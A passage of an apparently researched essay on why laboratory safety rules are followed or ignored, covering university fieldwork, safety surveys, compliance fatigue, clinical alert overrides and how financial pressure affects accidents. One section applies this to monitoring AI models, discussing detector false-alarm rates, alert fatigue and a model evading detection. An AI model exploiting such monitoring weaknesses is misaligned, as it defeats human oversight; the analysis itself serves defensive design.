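Eastern's list of penalties grew from two pages to twelve over hundreds of hours of negotiation. A minor incident could lead to a conversation or retraining. A moderately serious one could lead to a written warning or a suspension of the work until the laboratory had a plan to correct the problem. For a very serious incident, such as a deliberate violation or one that caused significant harm, the university could close the laboratory, cut off its funds or dismiss someone.

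No penalty was mandatory, and the departmental committee decided how serious an incident was. This allowed for the variety of laboratory work, but it also left the decision to the professor's colleagues. The head of radiation protection could remember only three incidents in more than 25 years that had been referred to the university's leadership.

Before the audit that would decide whether Eastern had met the consent decree, safety staff held a rehearsal and chose people they expected to do badly, partly because they hoped the real auditors would then be less likely to interview the same people. The auditors found full compliance, in the sense that the system was well designed, but also that many professors knew little about it. This looks like decoupling, although some of the staff wanted a result poor enough to keep the university's attention and money on safety.

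Silbey's group later tested whether rank affects compliance, using inspection records from 2006 to 2010. The records covered 236 laboratories in nine departments and contained 5,057 violations. Each laboratory had the same inspection team throughout, and all the coordinators used the same form.

Laboratories run by tenured professors had about 2.9 more violations a year than those run by untenured ones, after adjustment for department, laboratory size, publications and the professor's personal characteristics. That is a large difference, given that the average laboratory had somewhat more than four a year. Doubling a principal investigator's research funding was associated with roughly half a violation more.

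There is weaker evidence that a laboratory gets worse at following safety rules as its own funding grows. The estimate was in that direction but missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so Silbey's group was generous in treating it as confirmation.

Crowding could explain part of the effect of funding on violations. Huising and Silbey noticed that scientists with large grants often hired more people than they had benches for. The later analysis adjusted for the number of people in each laboratory but not for its space, so some of the extra violations may reflect crowding instead of a professor's indifference. The bias could also run the other way if inspectors overlooked faults in the laboratories of professors who intimidated them.

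The group's 105 interviews with coordinators and safety staff make indifference more plausible. The staff described professors who denied that the rules were relevant, disputed the findings or left them to a student or laboratory manager. One principal investigator had received the same findings for several years and said he hadn't thought they were important. He became more involved after the departmental committee put pressure on him, but his laboratory still needed prodding. These accounts come from inspectors whom the professors had ignored, and the professors might have described events differently. The accounts also concern a small minority of the faculty.

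After repeated failed inspections, the university sent professors in this minority a third letter, threatening to close their laboratories and warning that it would have to tell any federal agency that funded them. This letter always worked, even though the university had never closed a laboratory over safety. Closure was also little more than a theoretical power at UCLA before the 2008 fire, but professors there could ignore inspectors' findings. The letter may have worked because its threat was explicit and put the professor's own research at risk.

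### Safety staff who are there every day

Eastern's new coordinators started with little authority and little knowledge of the rules. They had to check whether chemicals were stored "appropriately", but their inspection checklist didn't explain what that meant. The specialists who could have explained it mostly ignored the coordinators.

Even a clear corridor was hard to define. A city inspector had recently emptied a building until its corridors satisfied him, and an interruption like that can ruin an experiment. Scientists wanted to know how many feet they had to leave clear. When a coordinator asked a safety specialist, the specialist said there was no general number because it depended on the corridor and the building.

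It took weeks of investigation to establish what researchers could pour down the sink. Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement would neutralise their waste, a belief one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement". This had been true in some buildings. One old building once had its own treatment plant, and several from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid. But builders had since removed some tanks and disconnected others, and scientists who moved to buildings that had never had tanks kept their old habits and taught them to their students. As a result, people broke the rules without deciding to, by doing what had once been safe in another building.

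The coordinators worked this out by talking to scientists and facilities staff and studying building plans. The sticker they then put above laboratory sinks listed 11 kinds of substance that could go down the drain. Everything else had to go into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that one list couldn't suit every laboratory and would create more waste for collection than necessary. The coordinators accepted these drawbacks because people were more likely to follow a single rule.

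Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. The coordinators used their knowledge of people and buildings to keep practice close to the rules, without expecting exact compliance. Huising and Silbey think the approach depends on a credible threat of outside inspection, staff with unscheduled time, and managers who leave them free to investigate. At Eastern, it satisfied the EPA, which lifted the consent decree in the seventh year.

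The coordinators' way of working together was also easy to lose. Senior administrators noticed that some coordinators were very good at their jobs but put this down to individual talent, and didn't see how much the group had worked out together. Some coordinators never joined in, and several of those left within months. The coordinators' written job description listed only three duties with a fixed schedule, so a manager looking for savings could easily have mistaken their most useful hours for idle time.

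The strongest evidence for the value of daily presence comes from a comparison of two groups of safety staff. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) reports a two-year study of 71 Eastern laboratories that both groups oversaw. Health physicists were responsible for radioactive materials and biosafety officers for biological ones. The two groups had similar resources and formal powers, but the health physicists did menial work with contaminated materials themselves, which regularly took them into the laboratories. The biosafety officers outsourced such work and saw researchers mainly at training sessions and annual inspections.

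Researchers grumbled among themselves about both the health physicists and the biosafety officers, but complained to managers only about the biosafety officers, who eventually lost control of some of their work. The health physicists had learned how each laboratory worked and could accommodate its needs, so they could get researchers to comply voluntarily and found it easier to be firm when necessary.

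Both groups dealt with the same laboratories, so the difference can't be due to one group having more difficult professors. It could be due to the hazard, since researchers may take radiation more seriously. At UCLA, too, radiation inspections led to far fewer repeat visits than chemical ones. Huising's comparison covers complaints and cooperation, but a laboratory that gets on well with its safety staff could still have an accident.

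Still, her result helps show what gives safety staff their standing. The University of California had relied partly on doctorates to make its chemical safety officers credible. At Eastern, safety staff seem to have earned more cooperation by doing the dirty work than by keeping a professional distance.

### Rules that protect the experiment

Scientists follow some rules for reasons of their own. In *Co-Opting Regulation*, Evans and Silbey (2021) studied a 41-member laboratory at an American medical school that researched blood diseases and cancer. For 17 months, Evans spent about two and a half days a week there, watching experiments and learning procedures as a newcomer would. She also interviewed 30 members.

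Evans and Silbey identified 33 recurring practices in 230 safety-related events. For each practice, they asked whether the scientists saw a threat to their bodies, the environment, the experiment or the trust between colleagues. Safety law mainly covers the first two.

| How the laboratory treated the practice | Number of practices | Threats recognised, out of four | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected everyone to comply | 15 | 4 | Signing the radioactivity log |
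| Let experienced scientists use their judgement | 6 | 1 to 3 | Wearing a lab coat |
| Relied on learned skill where no specific rule existed | 9 | 2 or 3 | Limiting toxic vapours |
| Complied mainly for inspections | 3 | 1 | Clearing corridors |

The scientists cleaned their ventilated hoods carefully. Several said they were worried about contamination ruining days or weeks of work, not about bacteria making them ill. Safety staff have to do much less to enforce a rule that also protects the samples.

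Some people broke the safety rules even though everyone was expected to follow them. One scientist found a radioactive spill in an oven that he let colleagues use. The last signature in the radioactivity log was his own, from months earlier. He emailed the whole laboratory and threatened to raise the spill at the next day's meeting. The person responsible came forward and had to repeat the radiation training. The scientist had used a record meant for outside regulators to hold his colleagues to account.

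Experienced scientists wore lab coats only for work they considered especially hazardous, so putting one on warned everyone nearby. People who wore one all the time looked like novices and were teased for it. A common joke was "Laboratory coats are for when you are cold." But the senior scientist made newcomers wear coats in the room where people worked with live cells, because he thought they didn't yet know enough to protect themselves in other ways.

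Evans and Silbey regard this as expert judgement and think the laboratory's mix of official rules and local practice made it resilient. Their view seems too favourable in the case of lab coats. A coat is most useful when a scientist has misjudged the danger, and newcomers teased for wearing one may stop before they have learned to judge it. Evans and Silbey have no injury figures to settle the question.

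Before the annual inspection, the senior scientist went round with a stick to check that there were 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling, as the fire rules required. The laboratory manager moved boxes out of the corridor. Afterwards, the laboratory gradually returned to its previous state. The scientists didn't bother to hide their mouth pipettes, which the rules forbade, because inspectors rarely enforced that ban. The senior scientist thought that inspections every three or six months would keep the laboratory in better order.

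Staff turnover is another reason old faults return. During the 17 months, 15 of the 41 members left and were replaced. Even those who stayed could forget what they had learned. One technician was throwing liquid waste into a bin for needles and other sharp objects, although a colleague had already taught him a method that produced very little liquid waste.

The pattern in the table is probably too neat, because Evans and Silbey used the same observations to judge which threats the scientists recognised and how strictly they followed each practice. A stronger test would be to have scientists rate the threats first and then send a different observer to record what they did.

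### Evidence from outside Eastern

Most of this research comes from one group of scholars, and much of it from one rich university. They do not name their sites, which protects the people they studied but makes the findings hard for others to check. The inspection records come from the early years of a new system, when some professors may still have been getting used to it.

Studying an elite university could bias the results in either direction. Its professors bring in large grants and are hard to replace, so rank may matter more there than elsewhere. But Eastern had more than fifty people in its central safety office, and a poorer university might have nobody to spend weeks tracing drains.

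Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, compared research laboratories with trucking and manufacturing. The manufacturing site was a unionised Canadian factory that made steel and car parts, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Do Industry Insiders View Regulations?* (2012). In all these settings, people saw regulators as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, depending on their own authority and expertise and how often they dealt with regulators. Senior scientists, who had a lot of autonomy and little contact with inspectors, tended to see them as an obstacle. Gray and Silbey suggest that these attitudes affect compliance but leave that for others to test.

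Other researchers have reached compatible conclusions about whether rules fit the work. *Making sense of safety*, an interview study of scientists who run laboratories, reports that they understood safety programmes through a professional identity formed during their education. If so, a short training course is unlikely to change how they see those programmes. *Resilience in the Middle* (2013), based on fieldwork in HIV treatment and research, reports that organisations have to interpret a rule a great deal before they can apply it. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* adds that much of what safety officers know is tacit and hard to pass on, which would make an experienced officer hard to replace.

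The University of California offers a more direct comparison, because its safety staff inspected real laboratories and were not testing Silbey's ideas. In mock inspections, they found similar gaps between the rules and how people worked. They did not compare senior and junior professors, so the evidence for an effect of rank still comes mainly from the records from 236 laboratories.

In UCLA's figures, lab coat violations almost disappeared once the university was making frequent unannounced inspections and one of its professors was facing criminal charges. This is harder to reconcile with Evans and Silbey's account, which implies that scientists would keep treating coats as optional because a coat protects only the wearer's body. The figures suggest that enough enforcement can make scientists follow even a rule that does nothing for their experiments.

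## Surveys of safety attitudes and compliance fatigue

Fieldwork shows how people behave in a few laboratories, most of them at one rich university. Surveys reach thousands of researchers but record only what they say about themselves. Most say they feel safe at work and many say the rules are tiresome, but these answers don't show whether they follow the rules.

### The 2012 international survey

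In June 2012 the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety invited scientists around the world to answer almost 100 questions. The center had opened at UCLA two years after Sheri Sangji's death. It ran the survey with BioRAFT, which sells safety compliance software, and the publisher of *Nature*. About 2,400 scientists replied, mostly from the United States and Britain. *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, gives the early results.

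Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?* reports that some 86% of respondents believed their laboratory was a safe place to work, and 95% said safety was very or quite important to them. Just under half had been injured at work, but most of these injuries were cuts and needle pricks, so they contradict the respondents' confidence less than they seem to. It is more worrying that 30% had seen at least one injury that needed medical attention, that only 60% had received training on the specific hazards they worked with, and that more than a quarter of junior researchers had hidden an injury from their supervisor, or at least not reported it.

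Junior and senior scientists gave different accounts of safety in their laboratories. About 40% of juniors said somebody worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of seniors. Only 12% of juniors said safety took precedence over everything else, compared with 36% of seniors. The juniors' answers are probably more accurate, because more than half of them spent over 40 hours a week at the bench, compared with only a fifth of seniors.

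When asked what stood in the way of better safety, respondents most often answered "time and hassle" and "apathy". Two-thirds thought inspections improved safety, but two-fifths thought training was more about complying with regulations than making the laboratory safer. Nearly a fifth said the rules had reduced their productivity. Neal Langerman, a safety consultant, told *Nature* that those who said this were simply wrong. He was too confident, since even the later comparison of wet and dry laboratories at the University of California could have missed a moderate loss of productivity.

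Nobody can calculate a proper response rate for this survey, because the organisers emailed scientists registered on *Nature*'s website and asked research leaders to pass the invitation on. Labcompare's *UC Center for Lab Safety, BioRAFT, and Nature Publishing Group Launch Survey* (2012) mentions "tens of thousands" of invitations. If that means at least 20,000, at most 12% replied. People who care about safety and people who resent it both had a reason to answer, so it is hard to guess which way the sample is biased.

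### Universities, government and industry

Imke Schröder of the UC center and her colleagues later compared the American respondents by employer. UCLA's summary, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), gives the sample sizes, and Ménard and Trant's *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (2020) gives the percentages.

| American respondents | Universities | Government | Industry |
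|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 991 | 133 | 120 |
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

Only 18% of the university researchers reported assessing risks before an experiment, compared with 43% in industry. With 120 people in the industrial group, the margin of error on its lab-coat figure is about 6 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 21 points. Training doesn't seem to explain it either, because Kansas State University's safety newsletter, describing the same study, reports that training was similar in all three settings. A company can discipline staff more easily than a university can discipline a professor. But companies may also do different work, and their staff may be more reluctant to admit lapses.

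In all three settings, researchers rated the risk of their work lower than their employers did. Bechtold (2018), in *What Affects Researchers' Risk Perception in Academic Labs?*, reports Schröder's finding that more than half of university researchers underestimated their risk. This matters because university and government researchers were more likely to wear protective equipment if they thought their work was dangerous.

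UCLA's summary emphasises the role of the principal investigator. Among junior university researchers whose principal investigator did not actively support safety, 72% reported witnessing or experiencing three or more major injuries. Where the principal investigator checked on safety, the figure was 36%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the full survey, in which only 30% had seen even one major injury. They may cover only people who had seen an injury. Schröder cautioned that the link was not necessarily causal. A junior researcher who has seen three colleagues get hurt is likely to doubt the principal investigator's commitment to safety, whatever the investigator did beforehand.

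### Feeling safe and following the rules

Ménard and Trant reviewed the field of academic laboratory safety and found very little that could support a policy. They found no annual count of accidents in university laboratories, and only one proper study of accidents across several institutions. That study covered 574 accidents at 13 institutions in Colorado between 1966 and 1984, 81% of them in teaching laboratories. Nobody has repeated it, and other papers had cited it seven times by April 2019.

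The surveys Ménard and Trant reviewed relied on self-reports, which researchers may improve, consciously or not, because they know they ought to wear goggles. Ménard and Trant found no study that compared people's attitudes to safety with their behaviour, though the two can differ. In a Canadian survey of 56 laboratory workers, 88% described safety as a high priority in their laboratory, but only 40% said they wore protective equipment at all times, and 27% never assessed the risks before starting work. One study of undergraduate training found that classes improved students' self-reported knowledge and attitudes without changing their behaviour.

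Few of the training studies had a control group, and most tested several measures at once, so when behaviour improved, nobody could tell which measure had worked. Ménard and Trant conclude that careless practice has become so normal in universities that insiders no longer notice it. They may be right, but the evidence they criticise is too weak to establish it.

*From Survey to Action* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from 245 laboratory workers at a large American university. Of those whose answers could be classified, 52% described their laboratory's work as moderate or high risk, yet 96% of respondents called the laboratory safe. The authors tentatively attribute this to the normalisation of risk, but someone who works with a dangerous virus inside a good cabinet can sensibly describe the work as high risk and the laboratory as safe. The finding that only 68% documented near misses is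 stronger evidence of a problem, because people have little basis for calling a laboratory safe if it keeps no such records. The response rate is unclear, because the paper gives 1,340 in one place as the number of people surveyed and in another as the number of replies.

Direct observation is rarer. At UC Riverside, safety staff walk through laboratories and record what each person is wearing. Monnig (2026) told researchers there in *12 Months of Research Safety* that overall compliance was 46% between October and December 2025. Until 2016, the settlement over Sangji's death required Riverside and nine other campuses to supply protective equipment.

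Without the same measure from 2016, nobody can tell whether compliance at Riverside got worse, although the 46% figure looks like erosion. The figure also depends on what counts as compliance. UC Riverside's *Personal Protective Equipment (PPE)* lists a buttoned coat, safety eyewear, long trousers, closed shoes and, at the bench, gloves. If one missing item makes a person non-compliant, and people forget each item independently, then 46% overall would mean about 86% compliance with each of the five. The settlement covered only chemistry and biochemistry, whereas the spot checks seem to cover laboratories generally. The figure does show that a free coat and a written policy are not enough to ensure compliance, even at a university where people have unusually strong reasons to remember why these measures exist. In 2026 the campus began sending the results of each check to the laboratory's supervisor,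 so later figures should help show whether this feedback improves compliance.

### How much research time administration takes

The most widely quoted figure for the burden of rules comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American funding agencies and universities that tries to reduce paperwork. Its second survey, *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014), received replies from 13,453 principal investigators with federal grants, a response rate of 26%. On average, they estimated that meeting requirements took up 42% of their research time on federal projects.

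Much of the 42% has nothing to do with regulation. Researchers spent 15% of their research time writing proposals and 8% writing reports, which is more than half of the total. The remaining 19% went to administration before and after the award, most commonly finances, personnel and accounting for staff time, with safety a small part. The survey also asked researchers which responsibilities frustrated them most, and 6,105 left comments.

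| Responsibility | Lost some research time to it | Of those, lost a substantial amount | Comments naming it as most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| General laboratory safety | 53% | 44% | 18 |
| Chemical safety | 44% | 42% | 24 |
| Biosafety | 34% | 43% | 58 |
| Radiation safety | 21% | 43% | 13 |
| Care and use of animals | 25% | 79% | 630 |

Per person affected, animal rules produced about forty times as many complaints as radiation rules. Schneider and colleagues found the comments by keyword search, so they probably missed some safety complaints that used other words, but hardly enough to close that gap. Animal research needs a committee's approval before it starts, then yearly reviews and a rewritten protocol every three years. Of the researchers with a substantial animal workload, 90% said preparing the first protocol took substantial time. Waiting for approval and rewriting protocols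 therefore seem to cause much more resentment than wearing goggles.

A common complaint about safety was that the rules didn't fit the work. Biologists objected that harmless strains of bacteria came under the same procedures as dangerous ones. Radiation users had to keep testing surfaces for contamination long after anyone had last used radioactive material. Several groups complained about repeating the same training every year. Most of the researchers who commented on biosafety agreed that its rules were critical, but thought the current ones weren't achieving their purpose.

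Masucci's *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (2025) reports that the share of time lost rose to 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, in the 2018 survey, from 42.3% in both earlier surveys. The share was surprisingly steady given the growth in regulation. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) calculates that 62% of the research rules that US authorities have issued or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. If time lost grew in proportion to the number of rules, the share should have risen by more than two points by 2018, though the survey predates the second half of that decade.

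Another possibility is that scientists can't estimate such a share accurately. They were recalling a year without timesheets, and those who felt overburdened may have overestimated. Three-quarters of those invited in 2012 didn't reply, and those who did may have been more irritated than the rest, or less busy.

The National Academies' committee offers 53 options for reform in seven areas, which include research with biological agents but not chemical safety. Its summary recommends making requirements consistent between agencies, automating compliance where possible and matching oversight to risk. The last is the most relevant to containment, because the committee argues that rules which ignore differences in risk use up effort on harmless work that could have gone into overseeing dangerous work. It also found that universities add to the burden by interpreting ambiguous rules in the strictest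 way, because they fear being found non-compliant.

Such reforms have a poor record. In 2016 Congress passed a law to create a board that would help harmonise research rules, but Leshner and Helman (2025), in *Simplify Research Regulations*, note that nobody ever created it. *Downsizing vs. Streamlining*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that simplifying rules takes expert staff. An agency that dismisses its experts may therefore fail to remove bad rules.

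### The compliance budget

The committee's argument assumes that people have only so much effort to give. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) had developed that idea for computer security in *The Compliance Budget*, after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They found that employees weigh the effort of each measure against its benefits to themselves and the company. Employees will put up with a limited amount of inconvenience for the company's sake, and once they reach that limit, they look for ways round the rules.

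If a researcher will accept 30 minutes of safety work a day and existing precautions take 25, a new log that takes 10 minutes puts the researcher 5 minutes over the limit. The researcher then skips something, and if managers check the log but nobody checks gloves, the researcher will stop wearing gloves. A rule with little value can therefore displace a valuable one, even if each seems to take little time by itself.

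Compliance fatigue differs from ordinary self-interest because it depends on the other rules a researcher has to follow. Someone who takes a shortcut to save two hours would take it whatever other rules existed, but a researcher with a compliance budget might follow a rule until an unrelated one was added. A university could test this by giving randomly chosen laboratories an extra form to complete and observing whether people in them wore gloves less often, though nobody seems to have done so.

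UCLA's reforms count against the simplest version of the theory, in which people have a fixed budget of effort for compliance. The reforms added classes and paperwork, so chemists should have cut back on something easy to skip, such as wearing lab coats. Instead, lab-coat violations almost disappeared. Beautement and colleagues expect monitoring and penalties to increase the effort people will accept, which could explain the result, since UCLA had greatly increased both. But if we can assume the budget grew whenever people comply, the theory can explain any result. Testing it would require measuring the budget before a new rule takes effect.

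For *Security Fatigue* (2016), Stanton and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed interviews with 40 ordinary computer users about online security and found a similar weariness. The interviewers hadn't asked about fatigue, but more than half of the participants brought it up in some form. They were tired of passwords and warnings, and some had concluded that nothing they did would make a difference. Stanton and colleagues recommended giving users fewer security decisions and making the right choice easy. The interviews are good evidence that the feeling exists but poor evidence of its effects, because nobody checked whether the weary participants took more risks than the others.

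### What hospital alerts reveal

Hospitals have better data because their computers record what people do. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the early studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

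Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined more than 157,000 alerts. Clinicians overrode about 53% of them, and reviewers who checked a sample of the overrides judged about 53% of those appropriate. So clinicians dismissed roughly a quarter of all the alerts when they should have heeded them. Another quarter or more were interruptions they were right to dismiss, and people learn to dismiss alerts through interruptions like these.

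In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to test what "alert fatigue" consists of. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept a reminder. If that effect compounds, clinicians who get four reminders in a visit are only about a third as likely to accept each one as those who get one. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians with more patients were no more likely to ignore reminders. Responses to a newly introduced reminder also didn't decline over the following months, as they would have if clinicians simply wore out.

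The study was observational, and a patient who sets off four reminders is probably ill enough to leave the doctor little time for any of them. Even so, it is some evidence against the idea that fatigue builds up over the years. In this clinic at least, fatigue depended on how many demands arrived together and how little new information they contained.

False alarms have a separate effect, which laboratory experiments isolate better. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students' response rates roughly matched the proportion of alarms that were genuine. This was because they had learned how reliable the alarms were, not because the alarms had exhausted them.

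On this evidence, the number of rules is the weakest of the usual explanations for fatigue, though it matters when several demands compete for the same few minutes. Comments on safety rules in the American workload survey often complain that the rules fit the work poorly, but these comments were a small share of the total, and people can complain about a rule and still follow it. False alarms have the clearest effect on behaviour. The causes also overlap, since to a biologist, a safety rule that treats a harmless strain as dangerous is a kind of false alarm.

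### Monitoring alerts in an AI lab

An AI lab that monitors its models is likely to get mostly false alarms, because dangerous actions should be rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 99% of dangerous actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million actions, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. An engineer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Students in the alarm experiment would have ignored nearly all of these alerts.

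A second stage of automated checking greatly reduces the number of false alerts that staff must examine. If automated investigators discard 99% of the false alerts and keep 95% of the real ones, about 100 false alerts and 94 real ones reach a person. Nearly half are then worth acting on, but the system misses five more dangerous actions. At 20 minutes an alert, staff need about 65 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours without the second stage. OpenAI's monitoring follows this two-stage design. The error rates used here are invented, and a model trying to avoid detection could make the actual rates worse.

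The experience of hospitals may also be a poor guide to AI labs. A doctor can override a warning with a click, whereas OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. That makes alerts harder to ignore, but it gives tired staff a reason to decide quickly that an alarm is false. Each pause also delays colleagues, who may press for less sensitive detectors. These could reduce alerts and fatigue but miss more of what the monitoring was meant to catch.

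A lab could find out whether this was happening by planting realistic alerts at random, as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners attentive. Asking staff how they feel about the alerts would not reveal it. If staff missed more planted alerts on busy days, the lab would need more people on call. If they missed more after a week of false alarms, it would need better detectors. If they missed more every month whatever the conditions, they would be gradually wearing out, an effect that Ancker and colleagues looked for among clinicians and didn't find.

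## How competition and tight schedules affect safety in other industries

Better detectors and more on-call staff cost money, and a lab with rivals has to consider whether it can afford them. Other industries have decades of injury and accident records, so economists can check what firms do when they are short of money or time. Work usually becomes more dangerous under these pressures. But debt and booming demand affect firms differently, and the evidence on booms is more relevant to AI companies.

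### Whether unsafe firms go out of business

Mark Pagell of University College Dublin and his colleagues followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014. They measured safety by disabling claims, which are insurance claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days or seemed likely to disable them permanently. Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the team had expected safer organisations to last longer, because they would attract and keep better staff. The team's paper, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), adds that the organisations with the best prospects gained the most from being unsafe.

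Organisations with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive if they had claims, unless the claims exceeded $9 million a quarter, which almost never happens. For organisations with fewer than 30 employees, having claims did little or nothing to improve their chances of survival. High claims costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing firms.

This doesn't prove that spending on safety causes companies to fail. Firms that are losing orders have fewer injuries because they do less work, and they are also more likely to close. Pagell's team controlled for growth, staff turnover and output per worker, but sometimes only through proxies, so some of this bias probably remains. They also couldn't identify how claims would help a firm survive. The random inspections in California reduced injuries without any detectable effect on survival, which is hard to explain if safety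 itself drives firms out of business.

The Oregon study is stronger evidence against the hope that markets drive dangerous employers out of business. Rosbach (2020), in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, reports the research team's view that firms rarely harm workers on purpose but correctly calculate that preventing all harm costs more than not preventing it.

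Investors may value a firm less when more of its workers are injured, even if the firm survives. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 American listed firms. A one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's injury rate went with a fall in its value the following year equal to 6.1% of its book assets, which is a smaller percentage of the value of a firm worth more than its assets. Value did not predict later injuries, which makes it less likely that falling value was causing the injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that bad management could still explain both.

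The two results are compatible, because a large firm can lose some of its value and still stay open for decades. Much of the loss probably comes from higher pay for dangerous work, downtime and poor morale. An AI lab avoids these when the harm falls on outsiders. Customers put little pressure on firms to be safe, even when their own safety is at stake. The transport economist Ian Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and attributes this to market failures.

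### Firms that are short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether an airline's profits in one year predicted its accidents in the next, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model sets an airline's expected accidents at *D* × exp(*Xβ*), where *D* is the number of departures and *X* includes the operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue), average flight length and the airline's experience. The coefficient on the margin was −0.97, so an increase of one standard deviation, or 7.6 percentage points, was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At early-1980s accident rates, that is a reduction from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

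That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 14% fewer accidents to 1% more. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years. The same airline had more accidents after less profitable years, which counts against the idea that some managers are simply good at both profits and safety.

The association was strongest among the smaller carriers, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14–19% fewer accidents. The largest carriers showed no clear effect. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because the federal aviation regulator watches them more closely. Only the first explanation would apply to a large AI lab, which can raise money easily but has no regulator inspecting its training runs every week.

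Cohn and Wardlaw found a similar pattern across industries. When a firm's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Next year's debt did not predict this year's injuries, so injuries seem unlikely to have caused the debt.

Debt isn't random, so they also looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

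- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In the credit crisis of 2007–08, some firms happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- As oil prices moved, oil companies had more or less cash to spend on their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries fell at workplaces whose parent firms gained cash, or rose where the firms lost it, relative to similar workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4–11.9%. That estimate involves a lot of scaling up, since the tax holiday was worth only about a quarter of a standard deviation and the measured fall in injuries was about 2.4%. Each event also has its own weakness. The oil comparison includes only 19 oil companies, and in the credit crisis the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends. Still,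 it would be quite a coincidence if three unrelated events all produced errors in the same direction.

Lenders can have the same effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries rise after a firm breaks the terms of a loan, because its creditors then press it to cut costs.

### Firms that are close to a target

Firms can cut corners on safety even when they aren't short of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied injuries at 868 listed American firms from 2002 to 2011. About one worker in 24 was injured at firms whose profits met or just beat stock analysts' forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at firms that missed or comfortably beat them, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. That is a difference of about 12%, or 5–15% after Caskey and Ozel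 adjusted for other firm characteristics.

Firms that just reach a forecast are the most likely to have strained for it. Among these firms, injuries were higher where staff produced more or where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The study can't show that managers knowingly traded injuries for profit. More likely, they gave more attention to a deadline a few weeks away than to an accident that might never happen.

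*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their own research, describes three situations in which the association was weaker: highly unionised industries, states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more, and firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Only the contracts have an obvious equivalent for AI containment. A government that buys a lot of AI could refuse to deal with labs with bad containment records, and that would work even if no employee got hurt.

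Peter Madsen, who also co-wrote the study of rocket launches, found the same pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal, and became 7% less likely for every 10% by which profits departed from it in either direction. This casts doubt on Rose's result, because her model allows risk only to rise or fall steadily with profit and so couldn't have detected a peak in the middle. But the airlines, the period and the measure of profit all differ, so both results could be right. An airline far below its goal may have given up on reaching it that year, and so have little to gain from cutting corners.

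### Firms in a boom

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of the safety rules both increased substantially. Injuries fell when mines received more cash without their production becoming more valuable. These findings are a reason to doubt an inference that might be drawn from the research on debt, that frontier AI labs can easily afford containment because they have raised enormous sums.

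A stoppage costs more when business is good. Suppose a mine takes in $100,000 a day and saves $50,000 in running costs on any day it closes. Closing for a day of repairs then costs it $50,000 in lost profit. If the price of its metal doubles, the same closure costs $150,000, although the repair is no more expensive and the danger hasn't changed.

AI labs have plenty of cash because investors think the next model could be extremely valuable, but that potential value also makes each week of delay expensive. In the mines, the cost of delay had a stronger effect than the extra cash. I would not assume the effect is the same size in AI labs, but a lab's wealth alone is a poor reason to expect it to be patient.

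### Organisations that work fast with few accidents

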